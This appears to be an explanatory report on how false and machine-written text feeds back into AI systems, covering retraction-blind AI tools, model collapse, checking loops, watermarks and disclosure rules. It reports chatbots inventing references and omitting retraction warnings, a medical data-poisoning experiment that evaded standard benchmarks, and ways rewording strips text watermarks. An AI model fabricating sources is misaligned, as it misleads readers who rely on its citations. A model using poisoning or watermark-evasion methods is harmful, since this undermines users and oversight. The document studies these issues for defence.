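When a journal retracts a paper, a model may already have been trained on the paper without the retraction notice, and a search tool may find the paper but miss the notice. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, the tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, and report whether and why the journal had retracted it.

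ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, didn't get all five right for any paper. In the overviews and lists of articles, the tools presented retracted papers without a warning in two (Copilot) to eight (SciSpace) of 15 cases.

The test covered only 15 papers, and the scoring was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong. The tests ran between June and September 2025, and developers have since replaced many of these models. Still, retractions are about the easiest corrections for a search tool to find, because journals announce them and databases list them, whereas most false claims are never retracted.

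A model can also start the loop by inventing a source. Fabricated references have already appeared in thousands of published papers, and *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A fabricated reference can have a believable title and authors but an identifier that belongs to an unrelated paper. Software that checks only whether the identifier works would accept it, and so might a later author who copies the reference list.

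### How much text is machine-written

These cases show that false claims can return, but not how often they do. People who expect this to be common usually point to the large amount of machine-written text.

In the most careful estimate for the web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's snapshots and scored them with Open Pangram, using Binoculars as a second detector for English. They corrected for the detectors' errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written.

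Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), which used the same archive and also used Open Pangram, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for pages entirely in English is much higher, at 33%.

Correcting for what the detector misses probably explains only part of this gap. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, finds a share *s* of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share *e* of the others, the true share is

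(*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

Pew flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the false-positive rate *e* is about 0.01. If the true share were 33%, the detector would have to find only 28% of machine-written pages to produce Pew's 10%. That would be a poor detector, so the two studies probably also differ in which pages they include and how much AI editing makes a page count as machine-written. Both found machine-written text most common on .com sites and much rarer on .edu and .gov sites.

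The share is higher among new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram. By mid-2025 it classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center likewise found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages in its samples carried a date, and Pew warns that the dated pages aren't a random selection.

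Estimates for scientific writing vary even more, mainly because they measure different things. An early estimate counted papers with unusually many words that chatbots favour, such as "meticulous" and "commendable". It found at least 60,000, slightly more than 1%, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites a later analysis of full texts, which found signs of AI assistance in 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025. Assistance can mean as little as polishing a paragraph. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) reports that when Pangram's developers scanned about 19,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, only 9% had more than half their text from AI.

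### From machine-written to false

None of these estimates counts false claims. A scientist who uses AI to translate an accurate paper adds machine-written text to the record but no errors.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether months with more AI text on the web also had a higher rate of false statements. They found no significant relationship (a correlation of −0.19, *p* = 0.27), although most of the US adults they surveyed believed there was one. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could have missed a modest increase in errors. The result is still evidence against the view that the rate of false statements must rise in proportion to the amount of AI text.

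Developers also process web text before training on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 describes three common precautions. The company *filtered* its web pages, favoring those that a program scored as similar to a set of better sources. It *deduplicated* them by removing near-identical documents. It also *weighted* its sources, so that training used the average passage from Wikipedia 3.4 times and the average passage from Common Crawl less than once. GPT-3 still learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" despite these precautions.

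Each precaution has a gap. A filter that favours pages resembling good ones selects for plausibility, and the bixonimania preprints were laid out like real papers. Deduplication removes copies but can miss paraphrases, which AI systems produce easily. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, so a hundred of them may add much less information than a hundred independent sites would.

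Weighting training data towards central websites should help more, because they contain less AI text. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central. Weighting backfires when a false claim gets into a trusted source, as bixonimania did when a medical journal printed it.

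### Why rare topics are most exposed

The best protection against a false claim is probably a lot of true text on the same question. Let *F* be the number of false passages about a question and *T* the number of true ones, and let *w*<sub>F</sub> and *w*<sub>T</sub> be how often the model sees each kind in training. The false share of what it reads on that question is

*w*<sub>F</sub>*F* / (*w*<sub>F</sub>*F* + *w*<sub>T</sub>*T*).

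Suppose someone publishes the same false claim on four pages. The table compares three questions, using invented numbers of true passages. Deduplication reduces the four false passages to one and keeps all the true ones. Weighting then presents each true passage to the model five times as often.

| True passages on the question | No precautions | Deduplication | Deduplication and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
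| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 6 | 40% | 14% | 3% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures show why a few pages were enough for bixonimania. Nobody had heard of the disease, so nobody had written that it didn't exist. A chatbot that searches the web has the same problem, since the pages it finds for a rare term may all come from one source. The figures are not probabilities of a wrong answer, because a model doesn't simply repeat the most common claim in its sources.

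The share of false text in a training corpus can be a misleading measure of risk. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, summarised in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. They trained models on a corpus containing 0.001% false medical text and compared them with models trained on the clean version. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed.

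Because medicine is only a small part of a general corpus, one part in 100,000 can be a sizable share of the text about a single treatment. If 0.01% of the corpus were about that treatment, adding that much false text about it would make 9% of what the model read on the subject false. The experiment imitated a deliberate attack, and accidental errors are unlikely to be so concentrated. The 4.8% also applies to adversarial prompts, not to ordinary patients' questions.

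Alber and colleagues also checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things like drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and roughly four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. This kind of check works best where medical knowledge is already settled. A made-up disease would be missing from the graph, but so would a real one first described last month, and a graph that software compiled from journals in 2025 could have listed bixonimania as real.

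## What repeated training on machine output does, with and without checking

If developers keep training new models partly on the output of earlier ones, small errors can add up from one model to the next. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*, but they disagree about what counts as collapse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the 28 papers they reviewed for *Position*. Some definitions require an increase in a model's average error on real data, which may be any increase, a catastrophic increase or an increase that never stops. Others concern the model's output, which may become less varied, leave out rare cases, blur distinct kinds of thing together or include things that real data would never contain. Another is that the model benefits less from additional data. Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition.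 In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training on its own pictures and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team thought the same plot showed no collapse because the error had stopped rising.

A model trained repeatedly on machine output can lose variety, gain false claims, or both. For people who rely on the model's claims, the most important thing is which of these happens. A medical model that has lost variety may never mention a rare disease, although everything it does say is true, while one that has gained false claims may describe a disease that doesn't exist.

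### The simplest case

Both problems appear in a model with only two parameters. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of *n* people, fits a normal distribution to the measurements and then discards them. The researcher draws *n* new numbers from the fitted distribution, fits another normal distribution to those, and keeps repeating these two steps.

The usual (maximum-likelihood) estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by (*n* − 1)/*n*, and after *t* rounds it is

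E[*σ*<sub>*t*</sub>²] = ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup> *σ*<sub>0</sub>².

With 100 numbers per round, about 37% (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of the original variance remains on average after 100 rounds. Most runs end with less than this, and about half end with less than 13%. A few runs with unusually large variances pull up the average.

The mean also drifts, moving each round by a random amount with variance *σ*<sub>*t*</sub>²/*n*. Over the same 100 rounds, these variances add up to 63% of the original variance, so the final mean is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from its starting value. The last model's heights vary too little and have the wrong average, even though every model was fitted correctly. Larger samples slow both effects. With 10,000 numbers per round, 99% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds.

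Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when estimating the variance keeps the *expected* variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts, not because rare cases are lost.

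Rare facts can disappear abruptly. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a developer draws 2,000 documents at random to train the next model. There is a 14% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, and the model only reproduces its training data, the disease will be missing from its output and from the output of any model trained only on that output.

### The experiment behind the alarm

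Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. They ran the whole experiment five times.

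Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the error as rising at first, then falling to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The output also became less varied, with more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. But some of it was text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

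When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse. The severe theoretical results assume that nobody keeps any. In the paper's general formula, each new training set combines a share *α* from the newest model, *β* from the previous training set and *γ* from the original data, and the theorems set *β* and *γ* to zero. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed a misprint that had set *α* to zero instead of *β*.) Yet the caption to the paper's diagram describes new output being added to the older data on the internet.

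### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether error still grows when new machine output is added to earlier training data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on those plus all the earlier ones. Error on the original kind of story rose from round to round with the new stories alone, but stayed level or fell when the earlier ones were kept. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment compares stable with drifting data more than it compares human with machine writing.

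The models with accumulating data were trained on more text, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version in which purely synthetic data replaced the old data, but the dataset grew just as fast. Performance still declined, but more slowly.

The results were much the same for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates faces, however, accumulation only slowed the rise in error. The faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer had glasses or accessories. A model can therefore lose rare features while its average error stays stable or rises slowly.

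### Where π²/6 comes from

The same team also proved that the error stays bounded in linear regression. The reason is easiest to see when the model estimates a single number. The first batch of data is real, and each later batch has the same size and comes from the latest model. Let *m*<sub>*n*</sub> be the estimate from all *n* batches together, which is the average of the batch averages. The average of batch *n* is the previous estimate plus a fresh chance error *e*<sub>*n*</sub>, so

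*m*<sub>*n*</sub> = [(*n* − 1)*m*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + (*m*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *e*<sub>*n*</sub>)] / *n* = *m*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *e*<sub>*n*</sub>/*n*.

If *v* is the expected squared error of an estimate from real data alone, round *n* adds *v*/*n*². The total is *v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), and the sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. If each batch replaces the last one, every round adds the full chance error *v*, so the total is *nv*. In the intermediate case, where the replacement batch is purely synthetic but grows each round, round *n* adds *v*/*n*, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

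| Rounds | Replace | Replace with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.645 |

*Expected squared error, as a multiple of the error from real data alone.*

By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, but the error is 63% higher than at the start. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that with large datasets the same bound holds for a broad family of statistical models, including logistic regression, which resembles the top layer of a language model. Under this bound, a model after any number of rounds is at least as accurate as one fitted to about 61% as much real data.

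The bound applies only to chance errors, which are as likely to push the estimate up as down. If every model instead shifts its output in the same direction by a fixed amount *b*, the equation above adds *b*/*n* in round *n*, starting with the second. After 100 rounds, the accumulated shift is 4.2*b*, compared with 99*b* if new data had replaced the old each time. Keeping the old data therefore slows the bias, but it still grows without limit.

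Developers may also be unable to train on all the accumulated data. Dey and Donoho simulated this by training each model on a random sample of fixed size from that data. The error seemed to level off above 1.645, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped growing or was still growing slowly.

### What real training looks like

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming results mostly come from conditions unlike those in AI companies. Existing web data remains available after a model is trained. Datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third, and developers have become better at filtering them. Companies also hold copies of the web from before machine-written text was common. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or endless rise in average error. But they expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't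 say how much or how quickly, and they think additional data may become less useful.

In a simple model of collapse from Shumailov and colleagues, each round redraws *D* items from a list of possible outcomes. The expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to *D* times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. At the scale of the web, this would take trillions of rounds, but rare outcomes, such as information about a rare disease, can disappear long before then.

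The more pessimistic view persists. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. The first statement can be true if any increase in error counts as collapse. The second may be true of a model that can learn only from its own output, but a developer with an old dataset can use it to train a new model.

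Most of this research follows one model and its descendants, but the web contains text from many models that learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these models as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. A model collapses if its error, relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, eventually grows without limit. Sources that never change, such as natural data or a model nobody updates any more, are stable. A group of models is unstable if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source. In the cases Wu and colleagues analyse, a model that learns from others collapses if and only if it belongs to an unstable group or a chain of arrows leads to it from one.

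Here, whether a model collapses depends less on how much of its training data is natural than on where the models that wrote the synthetic part got their own information. Suppose three models learn only from each other, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, however large its fixed share of natural data, as long as that share is below 100%. But a model trained entirely on synthetic text doesn't collapse if everything upstream of it draws on stable sources.

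The result describes what happens after unlimited rounds of training, and the damage can build slowly. If a tenth of a model's data comes from a source whose squared error grows by *v* each round, that source adds only about 0.01*v* per round to the model's squared error, because the one-tenth weight is squared. Few general-purpose models would be entirely cut off from human text. The warning seems more relevant to models in narrow fields, such as those of patient records that train mostly on other models' artificial records.

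### Selecting output with an imperfect check

The training described so far involves no checking, but in practice developers often have a model generate many answers, discard those that fail some test, and train on the rest. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studied how good the test has to be.

In one experiment, a model trained to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices got within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of problems. When it listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate on 60.4% of problems, so there were often good answers to select. But the candidate the model ranked highest was that accurate on only 19.2% of problems, so the model's own ranking often failed to pick them out.

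The theory deals with a model that learns to sort items into two classes from machine-made labels. Let *p* be the share of labels that are wrong, *φ* the probability that the check passes a correct label, and *ψ* the probability that it passes a wrong one. (In terms of the measures used for reviewers, *ψ* is 1 minus the catch rate, and *φ* is 1 minus the false-rejection rate.) With unlimited data, the trained model gets everything right if *p* is below

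*p*\* = 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*),

and everything wrong if *p* is above it. This amounts to majority rule. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after the check when (1 − *p*)*φ* is greater than *pψ*, which is the same condition.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of a model's claims are false, and a check passes 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 760 true and 80 false ones pass, so 9.5% of the claims that pass (80 of 840) are false. The 20% error rate is well below the breakdown point *p*\*, which is 70% here, so the theory predicts a perfect model for the sorting task, because scattered wrong labels cancel out when the model learns one general rule from all of them. But errors in separate facts don't cancel out this way. True claims about other drugs don't correct a false claim about one drug's dose, so 9.5% is the more relevant figure for a model that people consult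 for facts.

In the eigenvalue experiment, a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them, which had trained on only 200,000 correct examples. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. Noisier checks gave results in between, and the new model began to outperform its generator when *p*\* reached about 0.65.

The second experiment, on news summaries, shows that the strongest available model may not be the best checker. Llama 2 wrote the summaries, and Llama 3, which was better at the task, chose which ones to keep. The resulting model was about as good as one trained on a random selection, and worse than one trained on summaries that Llama 2 had chosen. Feng and colleagues found that *p*\* predicted this ranking, but the checker's skill at writing summaries did not. A developer would therefore have to measure how often a checker passes good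 and bad output from the specific model it is checking.

### Running the same check again

Repeating the check reduces the 9.5% share of false claims if each false claim has an independent 40% chance of passing each time. A second check then leaves 4.2% false, and ten checks leave almost none but also discard 40% of the true claims.

But a checker often passes the same errors every time, as the extra rounds of AI voting on mathematical solutions showed. If the 80 false claims that passed are all of a kind the checker cannot recognise, repeating the check removes none of them.

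A training loop can make this worse. Assume that each new model repeats claims in the proportions it saw in training, and that in every round the check still wrongly rejects a random 5% of true claims but passes all the false claims it can't recognise. The ratio of those false claims to true ones starts at 80 to 800, or 0.1, and rises to 0.1/0.95<sup>*r*</sup> after *r* rounds.

| Rounds of checking and retraining | False share if errors pass by chance | False share if the checker can't see them |
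|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 21.8% |

In the last column, the first round greatly reduces the share of false claims, but every later round increases it. By round 18 it is back above 20%. A developer who watched only the share of output that passed would see it rise from 84% in the first round to 96% in the twentieth, and might conclude that the model was still improving.

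### Moving towards the checker's view

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for linear regression. A model generates data, a checker filters it, and a new model trains only on what passed. The checker has its own estimate of the truth, which may be somewhat wrong, and accepts any data point close enough to what that estimate predicts.

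One round of training on filtered output removes some of the chance error left over from the small original dataset, but it also pulls the model towards the checker's estimate. If the checker is fairly accurate, the first effect outweighs the second and the model improves. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the model converges to the checker's estimate, provided the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the estimate the model converges to.

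A small example shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 0, the checker's estimate is −1, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate. Ignoring chance errors, a model that starts at 3 moves to 1, 0, −0.5, −0.75 and onwards towards −1. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then climbs towards 1. This model still ends up more accurate than it began, but one that started at 0.5 would end up less accurate.

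Yi and colleagues also tried the loop on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, had a second network, the checker, pick the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for each digit, and repeated this for 40 rounds. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality fell sharply. The best checker was trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator indirectly received information about them. Checkers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest ones, quality plateaued early or declined.

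The amount of data per round also matters. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spend Wisely* that a model trained on a fixed amount of accepted data each round can stay some distance below the best possible score, because each round adds new random errors. If the amount grows, the model can get as close to that score as the developer likes. Growing amounts also did better in their experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning. But the checker assigns this score, so more data brings the model closer to the truth only if the checker rewards the truth.

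In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026), Sheen and Zhou analyse a checker that has every right answer and accepts any answer within a set distance of it. They find that even then, stricter checking can increase a model's error, and some randomness in the model's answers can reduce that error.

To see why randomness helps, suppose the right answer is 10, the model's answers centre on 11, and the checker accepts anything from 9 to 11. If the answers have a standard deviation of 3, about a quarter pass, and those average 10.04. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, half pass, but they average 10.6 because nearly all of them are above 10. Since the checker can only choose among the answers it gets, even a perfect checker is less able to correct a model whose answers have lost variety.

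Stricter checking lets fewer answers pass, and a model trained on fewer answers picks up more chance error. Sheen and Zhou find that this added error can outweigh the benefit of stricter checking when developers update only some of a model's parameters, a common way to save computing. As the check gets stricter, error first falls and then rises. When developers update all the parameters, a check that is strict enough relative to the randomness shrinks the model's original error by a constant factor each round, as long as enough answers pass.

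### When the loop improves a model

The most favourable cases are code and mathematics, where developers can use compilers, unit tests, known answers or proof checkers. These checks pass unusually few wrong answers. If a check passes 95% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones, a model could be wrong 99% of the time and only 9.4% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. That is about the same share as in the earlier example, where only 20% of the claims were false to begin with. A model that is initially very weak at a task can therefore still learn from the few solutions it gets right.

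Unit tests still miss some faults, such as security holes. If insecure programs pass as often as secure ones, training on the programs that pass won't make security holes rarer. If insecure programs pass more often, perhaps because secure code is longer and fails more tests by accident, repeated training will make security holes more common.

Claims about history, medicine or policy usually have no comparable test. The checker is often another model, which may share some of the generator's errors. Such a checker can still remove careless mistakes, so a round or two of selection may well help. Further rounds mostly train the new model to match the checker's judgments, even where those are wrong.

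A second check can prevent this even if it misses most errors. Each kind of error becomes less common over time if it passes less often than true claims do. In the 20-round example, the errors that the checker couldn't detect became more common because they always passed, while true claims passed 95% of the time. Suppose a second, independent check has a 10% chance of catching each of those errors in every round and rejects no true claims. The errors then pass 90% of the time, and after 20 rounds 3.3% of the claims are false instead of 21.8%.

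## Records of where a claim came from and what was checked

A second, independent check is most useful when the checker knows what the first one covered, but readers can seldom find that out. *Provenance* is a record of where a claim came from, how it was produced and how it has been checked.

A record can show where the text of a claim came from, what evidence supports the claim, and how it was checked. Suppose a health website gives the highest safe daily dose of a drug as 40 milligrams. A full record would show that a chatbot drafted the page, that the figure is based on a particular clinical trial, and that a pharmacist compared it with the trial report in May. A page can have any one of these entries without the other two.

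A claim can be wrong even when every entry in its record is accurate. If the trial's staff misread their instruments, for example, the limit may be wrong. A true claim can also have no record. If someone anonymously posts the two prime factors of a huge number, anyone can check them by multiplying, without knowing who found them. An anonymous post saying that the drug damages the liver may also be true, but readers can do little with it until somebody finds the evidence. Records therefore matter most for claims that are hard to test directly.

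A good record saves checkers time and shows who is responsible for a mistake. A pharmacist who knows which trial the figure rests on can start there. If someone later discovers the faulty instruments, they can also find every other claim that depends on the trial. Nobody could do this for "vegetative electron microscopy", because the papers containing the phrase didn't show where it came from.

### Who or what wrote the text

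Camera makers and AI companies record the origin of images with an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes a file attaches a short note about how it did so and signs the note with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then confirm who signed the note and that nobody has altered it or the file since. But OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that people can strip the note out, and that uploading the file, resizing it or taking a screenshot can also destroy it. ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026) points out that copying plain text also leaves the note behind, because the note is attached to the file rather than the text itself.

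A *statistical watermark* is part of the wording, so it survives copying. A language model often has several suitable next words and picks among them at random, but a watermarked model uses a secret key to choose. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe how this works in SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude. The model draws several candidate words, scores each using the key and the preceding words, and picks one through a knockout tournament that favours higher scores. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores for a finished text and check whether they are higher than expected by chance.

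In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates, and every score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half the words in an unmarked text would then score 1. When the two candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time, since it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When the model draws the same word twice, the key has nothing to choose between, and the chance stays at a half. If the candidates differ for a share *d* of the words, the expected share of 1s is 1/2 + *d*/4. In an unmarked text of *n* words, that share varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), so the watermark raises it by

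(*d*/4) ÷ (1/(2√*n*)) = *d*√*n*/2 standard deviations.

With *d* at 0.4, a 400-word passage stands out by four standard deviations and a 100-word passage by only two. In computer code, the next word is often forced. If that lowered *d* to 0.1, even 400 words would stand out by just one standard deviation, too little to tell whether the passage was watermarked. When Nemecek and colleagues ran SynthID-Text on two openly available models, detection on code was close to chance.

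Rewording weakens the watermark quickly. If each score depends on a word and the four before it, replacing one word spoils up to five scores. Replacing a random quarter of the words leaves 24% (0.75⁵) of the scores intact, which shrinks a signal of four standard deviations to about one. OpenAI found a similar drop with its own watermark, textGrain. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

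Even an intact watermark shows only which model chose the words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude picks every word of it. So a chemist's careful paper would test positive after Claude translated it, while a statistic that Claude invented would carry no mark once a person had put it in their own words. A negative result also means little, because each company's detector detects only that company's mark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

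Few readers can run the test. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and OpenAI also limits access to approved researchers and expert organisations.

Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for much of how the watermarks behave. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't affect quality and can't identify users. Nemecek and colleagues found that the published method made no more difference to prose than changing the random seed, and reduced the correctness of code by at most three percentage points. But nobody outside the company can inspect the version in Claude. A company could secretly give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matched, and no outside test would reveal this. Critics of the watermark had no better evidence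 for their claims. For example, a tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

After-the-fact detectors such as Pangram need no key. Their makers train a model on human and AI writing to recognize the patterns typical of each, so it can test copied text from any company's system. Rewording can remove these patterns too. Some people also write with patterns that a detector links to AI, especially in formulaic technical fields or in a second language. An editor studying thousands of submissions can correct the overall results for a known error rate, but that correction doesn't help an individual author accused of using AI.

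| | Signed metadata | Statistical watermark | After-the-fact detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | A signed note in the file | A pattern set by a secret key | Habits typical of AI writing |
| Text copied elsewhere | Lost | Survives | Still testable |
| Text reworded | Lost | Fades quickly | Can fade |
| Who can test | Anyone with the file | Those the company approves | Anyone with the software |

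### What authors and companies must disclose

Authors could state that they used AI, and most leading journals ask them to. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in PNAS in February 2026, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times that.

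That ratio is only a rough guide to how many authors broke the rules, because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, and a few journals take disclosures in a cover letter or through the submission system. They also couldn't separate light polishing, which some journals don't ask authors to declare, from text a model wrote. Still, these gaps would have to be very large to explain a factor of 40.

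The policies seem to have made little difference. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without them. About two thirds of journals had a policy, and those journals produced two thirds of the disclosures, which is roughly what one would expect if policies had no effect. Some policies may have been too new to matter, as He and Bu don't know when each began. They suggest that authors may fear closer scrutiny or a worse reputation if they admit to using AI. If so, authors have more to lose by disclosing AI use than by staying silent.

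The European Union puts the main duty on AI companies instead. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which includes many chatbot answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers.

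Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, while OpenAI is introducing its ChatGPT watermark only in the EU. China, South Korea, India and parts of the United States have or plan labelling rules similar to the EU's, according to Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*.

Article 50 also requires professional users to put a visible label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, including science and public health. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, notes that checking only spelling, grammar or formatting doesn't count as review. The exemption gives publishers a reason to review what they publish. But readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a person or drafted by AI and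 then reviewed, or what any reviewer checked.

### Which evidence each claim rests on

Well before ChatGPT, researchers were trying to make the evidence behind claims easier to trace. A *nanopublication*, a format from around 2010, packages one scientific statement with its provenance in a form that software can read. For example, it might state that a drug lowers blood pressure and identify the study that found this. That is enough to trace a single finding, but most papers combine several findings and assumptions into an argument.

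Ma's proposed "blueprints" are graphs that accompany papers and also record the argument. The main nodes are claims, evidence and assumptions, with others for definitions and open questions. Labelled arrows show relationships between nodes, such as one supporting or contradicting another. A reviewer can object to any claim by attaching a "risk" node, which the author has to answer or accommodate.

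Part of the blueprint for Ma's own paper looks like this:

```
Writing a paper used to take effort,
which filtered out unreliable work  ──┐
                                      │
AI has made writing papers cheap    ──┼──> synthesis ──> The old filters
                                      │                  no longer work well
Checking papers has not become      ──┘
cheap to the same degree
```

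The synthesis node shows that the three premises support the conclusion only together. If each had its own arrow to the conclusion, a reader might think any one of them was enough. A reviewer who expects AI to make checking easy could attach a risk node to the third premise, and everyone could then see that the conclusion depends on whether AI does so.

Ma took the idea from leanblueprint, a tool mathematicians use to plan long Lean proofs. It splits a theorem into smaller statements, so many people can work on them at once, and marks those Lean has checked. In Ma's blueprints, however, a node's status records only the author's opinion, which a reviewer can dispute. The software also runs about a dozen automatic tests, including one that warns the author when a claim is marked as supported but has no supporting arrow.

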